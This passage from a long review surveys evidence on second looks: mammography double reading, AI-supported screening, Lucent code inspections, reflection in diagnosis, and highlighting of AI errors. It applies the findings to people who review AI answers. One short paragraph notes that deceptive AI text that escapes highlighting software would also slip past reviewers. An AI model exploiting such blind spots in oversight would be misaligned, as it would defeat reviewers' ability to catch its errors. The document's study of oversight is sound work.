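| Both readers, with arbitration | 15,149 | 3,355 | 11,794 | 82% | 2.8 |

At least one reader wanted to recall about 25,600 of these women, but arbitration cut that to 15,149. The full procedure found 289 more cancers than the first reader alone and raised 4,596 fewer false alarms. Thus d′ rose with arbitration, whereas in the worked example at the start, where either look could flag an output, the second look mostly loosened the criterion. The comparison with the first reader may slightly overstate the benefit of double reading, because first readers know that a colleague will check the same images and might decide differently if they worked alone.

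The main drawback of a second reading is the time it takes. Readers in the same programme spent an average of 69 seconds on each woman's mammograms, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. At that pace, the second readings took about 25 hours for each additional cancer detected, not counting the time spent arbitrating some 13,700 disagreements.

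The benefit also depends on who the second reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a 2009 study of eight radiologists, double reading with consensus raised the average hit rate from 63.9% to 68.6%. This meant 37 more cancers found, but also 148 more referrals. Two breast specialists, reading second, found 25 of the cancers that the first reader had missed. One cancer was missed because the first reader, who had spotted it, was overruled in the consensus discussion.

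### Whether the second reader knows the first verdict

Second readers who can see the first reader's decision seem to copy some recalls. Cooper and colleagues estimate that when the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

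If a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case usually skips arbitration because the two readers agree. The programme recalled 4.16% of women when second readers could see the first verdict and 3.96% when they couldn't, yet it found about 82% of cancers in both groups. Blinding may not explain the whole difference in recall rates, because first readers, who had no earlier verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, and most centres used only one of the two arrangements.

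Blinding had a different effect in a Dutch programme that recalled a woman if either reader voted to. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of the programme by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs found 76%. Blinded pairs also raised more false alarms (2.6% of women, compared with 2.2%). Dutch second readers may have deferred to "clear" verdicts when they saw them, although the English readers didn't appear to.

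### Rare cancers and long sessions

Two readers may also miss the same cancers because they work under the same conditions. One such condition is the rarity of cancer. In laboratory searches, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens in a clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each case went to one radiologist, and the added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a test session, where the prevalence was 50%.

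The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the test, a difference that was not statistically significant. These rates put the criterion (c) at about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the test, so the radiologists needed less evidence to recall someone in the test. The rates give a somewhat higher d′ in the test (1.8 compared with 1.4), but 50 cancers are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

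The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were all detectable, since at least one of the six test readers found each of them and seven were found by all six. Apart from prevalence, the test also differed from the clinic because the radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the test. If the misses happen because cancer is rare, double reading doesn't remove the cause, because the second reader sees as few cancers as the first.

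Fatigue is another condition that readers might share. If attention fades over a batch of mammograms and both readers follow the same order, they will both be least attentive for the women at the end. The English CO-OPS trial tested a simple remedy: having the second reader take the batch in reverse. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, where 360 readers examined the mammograms in batches of about 35.

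Reversing the reading order made no significant difference. Pairs who read in opposite orders found cancer in 0.88% of women (5,272 cancers), and pairs who read in the same order found it in 0.87% (5,212). The two groups also recalled similar shares of women (4.14% and 4.17%) and disagreed about equally often (3.43% and 3.48%).

The remedy probably failed because the readers' detection had not declined. They were about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman of a batch as in the first. The share of women an individual reader wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%. In their 2024 analysis of the same trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also counted cancers that screening had missed. The hit rate stayed steady as readers went through 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, while recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman fell from 74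 to 55 seconds.

The researchers suggest that readers adopt a stricter criterion as they go. Early in a session, readers recall women with such slight signs that they miss few cancers when they later stop recalling such women. Where readers already recall only clearer cases, the same shift could make them miss more cancers. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that the researchers discuss, readers found slightly fewer cancers as sessions went on, although false alarms fell much more. The English readers were also experts who set their own pace and chose when to rest, so the result may not apply to a reviewer who has to get through a queue of AI answers by a deadline.

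### What two readers miss

Screening in Germany finds only about 70% of cancers even with double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the English counts in the table, the first reader missed 25% of cancers and the second missed 21%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 5%, but the full procedure missed 18%. Applying the earlier formula to two people instead of two looks by one person gives a value of about 17% for d, the share of cancers that neither reader could detect.

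Many of these cancers were probably not visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who had interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. In 69% of cases, they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

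If the same share applied in England, only about 225 of the 724 cancers would have been visible, and d would fall to about 6%. By this crude estimate, the pairs would still have missed over four times as many visible cancers as expected by chance. Part of the excess may arise because some cancers are fainter than others, as with the letters in the search experiments.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers in women screened in Australia whose previous mammograms had been called normal by both readers. Experienced radiologists re-examined those earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to a recall. Just over half had left no visible sign, and the rest had left signs too slight to act on.

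Two AI models that the researchers had fine-tuned on Australian mammograms flagged 83% and 80% of the cancers that the original readers should have caught, compared with 69% and 67% without fine-tuning. These results may not mean that an AI reader could have caught four fifths of what two people missed, because the paper does not make clear whether the models read the earlier mammograms or the ones on which the programme eventually found the cancers. The better model was probably reading the later ones, after the cancers had had time to grow, since it also flagged 89% of the cancers that had been invisible on the earlier images. *AI software as a third reader* gives a lower figure for Transpara, a commercial AI system that flags about half of interval cancers.

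If a mammogram doesn't show a cancer, having more people read it won't help find the cancer, but a different test might. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women who had clear mammograms but whom an AI had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who also had an MRI.

### AI in place of most second readings

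The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard double reading with a procedure that used Transpara software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the images before switching the marks on.

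Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the final results on interval cancers.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
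| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence that it prevented later cancers is weaker. The rates in the table amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. In November 2026, England began a larger trial of AI-aided screening that is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

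A radiologist who switched on the marks was taking a second look at their own case with new information. But we can't tell from MASAI how much this helped, because radiologists could see the risk score from the start and were instructed to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The number of readers also changed. The trial still suggests that an organisation short of reviewers could reserve second readings for the riskiest items, if it has a risk score as good as Transpara's.

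### The same reader looking again

Double reading does not measure what the first reader would have found by looking again. In the English data, the second readers found 160 more cancers than the first readers, which Cooper and colleagues suggest may be because more senior staff tended to read second. If the second readers had worked alone, they would therefore have produced more than half of the 289-cancer gain without any second look. The rest includes cancers that the first reader missed by chance and might have caught on another look, and cancers that only someone with different training or habits would have recognised.

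A screening programme could separate these by sending some cases back to the original reader weeks later, unmarked, and others to a colleague of similar skill. Memory might not interfere much, since the radiologists in both halves of the experiment by Evans and colleagues did not report remembering any of the cases.

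## Two inspections of the same code at Lucent

The English screening data could not separate the value of a second reading from that of a more senior reader. A 1990s experiment at Lucent Technologies, an American maker of telephone equipment, came closer to separating the two. The researchers chose reviewers at random and varied both how many people inspected each piece of code and how many teams the reviewers formed.

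In a software inspection, people look for defects by reading code instead of running it. Most inspections have three steps. Each reviewer first reads the code alone and lists suspected defects. The reviewers then meet the author, go through the code together, decide which suspected defects are real and look for more. Finally, the author repairs the code. This takes a lot of work. A typical release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch could need about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people.

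Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied a compiler that Lucent was building for the switch's developers. Over 18 months, they followed 88 inspections, which covered about 300 lines of code on average. They randomly assigned each inspection one, two or four reviewers per team (not counting the author) and one or two sessions. Most of the reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, who had no checklists.

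In two-session inspections, each session had a different team, with no members in common. The second session was a second look by other people, like the second reading of a mammogram. The code's author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began, and sometimes had to leave them in place so that both teams read the same code. The researchers considered two teams of four too expensive to test.

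### What the second team added

The main measure was the number of true defects found per thousand lines of code.

| Comparison (number of inspections) | Total reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams of one (23) and one team of one (7) | 2 and 1 | Two teams found more |
| Two teams of two (19) and one team of two (26) | 4 and 2 | No significant difference |
| Two teams of one (23) and one team of two (26) | 2 and 2 | No significant difference |
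| Two teams of two (19) and one team of four (13) | 4 and 4 | No significant difference |

A second session helped only when each session had a single reviewer, and adding it also doubled the number of reviewers from one to two. When the total number of reviewers was equal, splitting them into two teams made no significant difference. In single-session inspections, pairs found more defects than lone reviewers and about as many as teams of four.

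The result for lone reviewers rests on only seven inspections, but their timing makes it more convincing. Lucent stopped using lone reviewers early in the project because they found so few defects. The earliest inspections found a median of 18 defects per thousand lines, compared with 10 later, so lone reviewers should have had an advantage.

It is harder to explain why a second pair added nothing measurable. When two pairs inspected the same unrepaired code, they usually found similar numbers of defects and almost never the same ones, so the second pair roughly doubled the total for that code. Yet the combined totals were not significantly higher than those of single pairs inspecting other code. The second pairs did spend time inspecting, since total hours rose with the number of reviewers.

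Differences between pieces of code may have hidden the benefit of a second session. The researchers' simulations suggested that five inspections per arrangement could reveal a fairly small difference in detection, but the precision depended heavily on how much the number of defects varied between pieces of code. Comparing two teams on the same code avoids this problem, and the result favours a second session. Porter and colleagues conclude that two sessions may not be worth the extra effort. Their data support this for the choice between one team of four and two teams of two, but they are weak evidence that a second pair adds nothing to the first.

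Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the experiment can't show what share either team missed. Only 18% of the issues recorded at the meetings were true defects, meaning the author had to correct a failure to meet the requirements or design, or an inefficiency. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change. Before the meetings, only 13% of the issues on reviewers' own lists were true defects. At the meetings, teams removed about a quarter of the listed issues, and teams of four removed more than pairs did. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the issues the larger teams removed were real defects.

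### Repairing the code between sessions

Repairing the defects the first team found should help the second team if it would otherwise spend time rediscovering them. Only nine inspections used repair, four with teams of two and five with teams of one, and they had no advantage over unrepaired inspections from the same period. Repair seemed to help teams of two before timing was taken into account, but all nine inspections took place fairly early, when inspections tended to find more defects. The two teams rarely found the same defects, so there was little duplicated work to prevent.

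Repair did cause delays with teams of two, where the median wait between requesting an inspection and completing the last meeting was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. Porter and Votta, two of the researchers, attribute the delay to the time it took to schedule the second inspection (*What Makes Inspections Work?*, 1997). Code authors also complained that they were doing twice the work, and Lucent stopped using both repair arrangements.

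Lucent later tried a web-based system that replaced the meeting with shared comments and let authors start repairs as soon as a reviewer reported a defect. Early results suggested that it shortened inspections by about 25% and that reviewers found no fewer defects. For an organisation with little time, the wait for a second reviewer may therefore matter more than the reviewer's reading time.

### Estimating how many defects remain

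Before ordering another inspection, an organisation would like to know how many defects are left. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish, estimates this from the overlap between two independent reviewers' finds. Suppose Reviewer A finds 12 defects, Reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B has found half of A's defects. If B was equally likely to find any defect, B's 10 finds are about half of all the defects, which gives a total of 20:

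estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together, the reviewers found 16 different defects, so about four remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain how to use the estimate to decide whether to inspect the code again. The organisation sets a minimum share of defects that an inspection should find, and orders another inspection if the estimated share is lower. With a minimum of 70%, this code passes, because 16 out of 20 is 80%. If only three defects had been found by both A and B, they would have found 19 different defects out of an estimated 40. The code would then need another inspection, even though the reviewers had found more defects.

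The estimate can be far too low when some defects are much harder to find than others. Suppose the code contains 20 easy defects, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 20 defects and they share 16.4, so the formula gives a total of about 24. Together they appear to have found 97% of the defects but have found only 59%. The estimate also leaves out any defects that neither reviewer can find. Two reviewers of AI answers could therefore accept the same plausible but invented citations, agree closely on everything else, and conclude that almost no errors remain.

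Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent but rejected it because their data did not fit its assumptions. For example, reviewers often found completely different defects, which makes the formula divide by zero. A very small overlap could mean that many defects remain, or that the reviewers tend to notice different kinds of defect.

A version by Chapman avoids dividing by zero by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. If two reviewers find five and four defects with none in common, the estimate is (6 × 5) / 1 − 1, or 29. With one defect in common, it is 14. A single match roughly halves the estimate, which is a serious problem for short pieces of code. At the median rate of 12 defects per thousand lines, reviewers would find only three or four defects in a 300-line piece of Lucent's code.

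Despite this, Chapman's version performed best in El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of two reviewers inspecting code with 30 defects. It led to better decisions than never reinspecting, which they describe as the usual practice. They cite a Hewlett-Packard survey in which over half of respondents had never reinspected anything, and a literature review in which inspections found an average of only 57% of defects. Estimates based on few finds reportedly tend to be too low, so Biffl and Grossmann (2001) tested whether adding the results of a second inspection improves the estimates.

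### Differences between reviewers and between pieces of code

The number of defects found varied widely even among inspections with the same arrangement. In a follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) built a statistical model to explain why. The size of the code, its function in the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. Team size, number of sessions and repair had no significant effect (p = 0.61, 0.51 and 0.22). Porter and Votta put their combined contribution at 3%.

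The analysis suggests that who inspects the code matters more than how an organisation arranges the inspection. But adjusting for the two reviewers may understate the value of adding people. A random group of four from a pool of 11 is twice as likely to include a given reviewer as a group of two, so a larger group has a better chance of including someone who is good at finding defects. The adjustment removes that advantage from the estimated effect of team size or a second session.

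The researchers also chose the model after trying many combinations of factors, which tends to exaggerate how much the chosen factors explain. They could not fully separate the effect of the code's function from that of its author, because particular developers wrote particular parts of the compiler. All the data came from one project, so the percentages may be quite different in other projects.

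If reviewers' methods account for some of these differences, teaching better methods might help more than adding sessions. Porter and Votta describe an experiment in which 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, in teams of three, inspected software requirements. Some had a checklist, some used no particular method, and some followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect. Teams using scenarios found more defects than the others. Their members were better at finding the defects their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding the rest. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those with no particular method.

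Reviewers of AI answers could divide the work similarly, with one tracing every figure to its source and the other checking whether each citation supports its claim. The usual alternative is to ask both to read the whole answer for anything wrong.

### The same people inspecting again

In the Lucent experiment, no reviewer inspected the same code twice. In *Investigating the Cost-Effectiveness of Reinspections in Software Development*, Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001) had 31 student teams inspect a software requirements document, then inspect it again after the defects found the first time had been removed. The second inspection brought significantly smaller benefits than the first, but it was still worth its cost for most teams, even under conservative assumptions about the value of finding a defect early.

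Fewer defects were left to find the second time, so a smaller benefit does not mean that the teams searched less well. The net gain depended heavily on the number of major defects and the estimated benefit of finding them. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000), recommends considering reinspection, particularly for documents likely to contain many undetected defects. But the experiment did not compare the second inspection with a longer first one, so it doesn't show whether returning to the document was better than continuing to read.

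Another experiment that Porter and Votta describe, with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers, compared a second individual reading with a meeting. In one arrangement, reviewers searched a document alone and later did so again. In another, they searched alone and then met to combine the defects they had found and look for more. The two groups found similar numbers of defects in the first phase, but those who searched alone again found more new defects in the second.

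This is unusually direct evidence that people can find new errors by rereading the same document, although the study compared rereading with a meeting, not with stopping after one reading. Meetings, however, reduced false alarms. An organisation might therefore have reviewers reread alone to find more errors, and hold meetings only when it needs to decide which reported errors are real.

### How fast reviewers read

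Reviewers also need enough time for each reading. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers using the Personal Software Process, a method in which they review their own work and record their time and defects. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after the researchers accounted for developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. A later study of data from courses on the same method, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), found that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design.

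This evidence accounts for ability, so it is stronger than a plain comparison of fast and slow readers, such as the correlation in Peltier and Becker's visual search experiment. But the developers were not randomly assigned a speed. Finding defects can also slow a review down, as Porter and colleagues warn about Lucent, where reviewers' preparation time was only weakly correlated with the number of defects they found (0.26).

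At the recommended rate, a careful review of a 300-line piece of code like those at Lucent would take an hour and a half. A reviewer would get through about three lines a minute, so two one-minute looks at a long program would leave most of it unread.

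## Delays, prompts to reconsider and highlighted text

Slower reading and second reviewers take a lot of time. A quicker option is to make one reviewer think again, for example by asking them to reconsider, delaying the AI's answer or highlighting passages that might be wrong. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's first diagnosis of a written case with the same doctor's second.

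### Reconsidering a diagnosis

In guided reflection, a doctor writes down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, then lists the case details for and against it. The doctor does the same for several alternatives, ranks them all and chooses a final diagnosis. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested this with 186 students, who each diagnosed four fictional patients. One group gave only a first impression. The others completed the whole process, with either two or six alternatives.

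The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a split that could easily be due to chance. Their final diagnoses were correct in 42% of cases with two alternatives and 41% with six, compared with 47% in the first-impression group. These differences were not significant either, and the students' confidence barely changed.

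When students reflected, they listed the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases but often failed to choose it. Asking them for six alternatives didn't help, partly because they could think of only three on average.

Several earlier studies had found that guided reflection improved diagnosis, particularly in complex cases. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students gain less than experienced doctors because they already reason slowly and deliberately. The students' "first impressions" may have been fairly deliberate, since they had up to 15 minutes per case.

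Doctors further into their training also rarely change their minds. In a Canadian experiment, 47 residents (doctors training in a specialty) quickly diagnosed 16 written cases, then reviewed them with instructions to reconsider every diagnosis carefully. They revised only 8% of their diagnoses. Their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322 out of 745.

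The residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong, since the diagnoses they revised had scored about half as high as the ones they kept. But they left 82% of their completely wrong diagnoses unchanged. They spent 97 seconds on each case at first and only 17 seconds on the second pass, but so few diagnoses improved that the second pass took about 16 minutes for each additional correct one. Half of the residents could reread the full case, while the rest saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case made more revisions but were no more accurate.

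In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues found that a longer second look brought a somewhat larger gain. They gave 167 physicians in Switzerland eight difficult cases and asked for a quick first diagnosis of each. The physicians then immediately returned to the case and gave a final diagnosis. Some had no further instructions, while others had to write down evidence for their first diagnosis, evidence against it, or both.

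Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. All four groups improved, and the differences between them were not significant, so searching for contrary evidence had no clear benefit. The second look took about two minutes per case, or roughly 50 minutes for each full point gained. In earlier studies that Mamede and colleagues describe, physicians also had to propose alternative diagnoses and examine the evidence for each. Their accuracy rose by 40% or more in relative terms, but reflection took five to seven minutes per case.

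Mamede and colleagues argue that returning to a finished diagnosis prompts people to search for mistakes in a way that being careful from the start does not. They cite an experiment in which physicians told to be careful and reflective did no better than those told to be quick. But their own experiment had no group that spent the extra two minutes on the first diagnosis, so it doesn't show that returning to a case is better than spending longer on it the first time.

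### Rushed and unhurried judgements of headlines

Reconsidering had a clearer benefit when researchers rushed the first answer. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed 1,012 people 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false, and asked whether each was accurate. About 600 people answered twice. The first time, they had seven seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered. They then saw the headline again, with no time limit and no dots to remember. The other 400 or so answered once, with no time limit.

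When people reconsidered, they believed fewer false headlines. Judging by the paper's regression coefficients, the odds of someone calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third, while the odds for true headlines hardly changed. (These estimates assume that the statistical model used false headlines as its baseline.) The effect was similar whether or not a headline suited the person's politics, and a separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines gave the same pattern. Reconsidering therefore improved people's sensitivity to the difference between true and false headlines.

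However, answering twice was no better than answering once without a time limit. With neutral headlines, people who had given a rushed answer first ended up slightly worse at telling true from false than people who answered once in their own time. The same was true of political headlines that went against a person's own side, but not of those that favoured it. Bago and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which an earlier answer pulls a later one towards it. A reviewer who rushes a first decision on each AI answer may likewise judge those answers less well later.

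People also made mistakes for different reasons in the headline task than in diagnosis. Many people know enough to find a fabricated headline implausible, but the time limit and the dots made it harder to use that knowledge. The Canadian residents spent over a minute and a half on each case with nothing else to remember. If they still chose the wrong diagnosis, they may not have known enough to recognise the right one, in which case another 17 seconds would not help.

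### Making people think before they see the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to stop people accepting an AI's advice without thinking. They call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgement and encourage a more analytical one.

In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

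Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and in one version they also saw a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The rest had one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message told them the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The column for correct suggestions is a rough estimate worked out from the other two accuracy columns.

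| Type of help | All questions | AI correct (estimate) | AI wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 67% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The estimates suggest that forcing also made people reject some good advice. If so, with a gain of 19 percentage points on wrong suggestions and a loss of 5 on correct ones, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile for a reviewer whose main job is to catch serious errors.

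The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the 30-second wait was not clearly better or worse than the other two. People waited before seeing the AI's suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view. With an "accept" button that stays grey for 30 seconds, the reviewer has already read the answer and may just wait for the button to work. The experiment doesn't show whether that kind of delay helps. Penalties for fast responses did little to help people searching for rare targets.

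Forcing may also be unpopular. People tended to do better on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system less. Forcing also helped some people more than others. It raised the share of fully correct answers on the AI's errors from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that was not statistically significant.

### Highlighting possible errors

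The cognitive forcing designs gave people no hint of which suggestions were wrong. Highlighting can give such a hint, and checking the highlighted text should take less time than checking every claim in an answer, which is comparable to Li and colleagues' boxes around every letter. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment on highlighting at the consulting company Accenture. The participants were 140 of the company's research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary by an Accenture executive.

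Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and could use as much of it as they liked and consult any source. One group saw the text without highlighting. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a list in blue of material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A third group saw both of these plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and other sources.

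People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with it. The effect on omissions was larger. People caught 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with errors and omissions marked, and 48% with all three colours. Omissions are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to see. Even when given a list of the missing material, people added only about half of it, though they may have left some out deliberately.

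Marking only errors and omissions did not significantly increase the time people took. When purple highlighting also marked text that was probably correct, people took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second than without any highlighting. The purple highlighting therefore seems to have slowed people down without helping them catch more omissions.

The researchers also left some planted errors unmarked to see whether highlighting affected how people checked the rest of the text. But MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate detection rate for those errors. That rate matters because people may assume that unmarked text is safe. For example, a reviewer might catch 50% of all errors without highlighting, but 80% of marked errors and only 20% of unmarked ones with it. If the software marks 80% of the errors, the reviewer catches 68% overall. If it marks 40%, the reviewer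 catches only 44%, which is worse than with no highlighting.

Deceptive text could make this problem worse. A false claim plausible enough for the highlighting software to miss may also be hard for reviewers to spot, and they would be less likely to check it because it is not highlighted.

Both algorithms and people produced the highlights, so the experiment probably shows the effect of good highlighting rather than the effect of current software. The article also doesn't report how often participants removed correct statements, so they could have caught more errors partly because they were more willing to remove statements in general.

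Highlighting didn't make people feel more aware of what errors to look for, since all three groups gave almost the same answers when asked about this. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole reports that Gosline, an MIT researcher on the project, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. But similar answers across the groups don't show that people overrated themselves. The highlighting may have shown people where the errors were without teaching them how to find others.

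### Requiring a corrected value

Another way to make reviewers think is to have them supply the right answer whenever they say the AI's is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had actually chosen. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

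Some participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The others also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, which made flagging more work than approving. The second group missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but there was no difference once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, accuracy could stay the same only if the false-alarm rate fell by more than the miss rate rose. The requirement therefore seems mainly to have made people less willing to mark figures as wrong. If missing an error is worse than checking a correct figure, the requirement could make review worse without lowering accuracy.

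Beck and colleagues think people flagged less to avoid the extra work. That could explain the additional misses, but some people may also have looked for the correct value, found that the AI was right and withdrawn their objection, which would be a useful second look. The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the flagged ones, so that the effort of correcting an error doesn't influence whether people report it.

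Other attempts to influence reviewers had little effect. Half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this didn't improve their accuracy. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures participants saw were all correct or all wrong.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among the participants in Beck and colleagues' study who had completed a survey about AI, those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also raised more false alarms. However, Peters and Scharlau found that telling people to be sceptical made them perform worse. Choosing reviewers who are already sceptical may therefore work better than telling others to be sceptical, but Beck and colleagues' finding is only a correlation.

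People spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure whether they judged it correctly or not. In the adjusted analysis, however, people who took longer overall were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they raised more false alarms.

### Knowledge and new evidence

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most of the errors they could find by comparing a figure with the table. They caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count, even though the rules were on every screen. Judging one correct figure required knowledge of two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

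A prompt to check again could help someone who missed a swapped digit, because they will recognise the mistake once they look at the affected number. The same prompt is unlikely to help someone who doesn't understand the accounting rule behind a figure. They may approve the figure again, or become suspicious and start flagging correct figures too.

Training might help with errors of this kind, depending on what people learn. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on doctors in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*. They concluded that teaching people to recognise their biases doesn't reduce errors, but that helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small, consistent benefits.

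Reconsidering can also help if it leads people back to the evidence. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti (2013) had medical residents examine a simulator that reproduces the signs of heart conditions, then gave them a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination. The checklist improved diagnoses only among residents who could examine the simulator again. The others had to rely on their memory of the first examination, which couldn't include a heart murmur they had missed.

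Access to the evidence isn't always enough, since the Canadian residents who could reread the full case did no better than those who couldn't. Their second look was brief, and they had no checklist. Asking someone who is reviewing an AI answer to open the source of a particular figure and compare the two is therefore likely to be more useful than asking a general "Are you sure?" Reviewers should be asked to do this for figures they approve as well as those they flag. Otherwise, approving becomes the easier choice, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

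## Arguments for rival answers set side by side

A reviewer can compare a figure with its source only if they know which figure to doubt. An argument for a different answer can help, because the reviewer can look for where the two arguments disagree. Suppose an AI system concludes that a contract is binding because the buyer accepted the offer by letter on 3 March. A rival argument concludes that no contract exists, because the offer expired on 1 March. The reviewer now has one date to check in one document. If the first answer never mentioned an expiry date, rereading it would probably not have led the reviewer to check for one. Comparative inspection could therefore lower d, the share of errors the reviewer cannot find.

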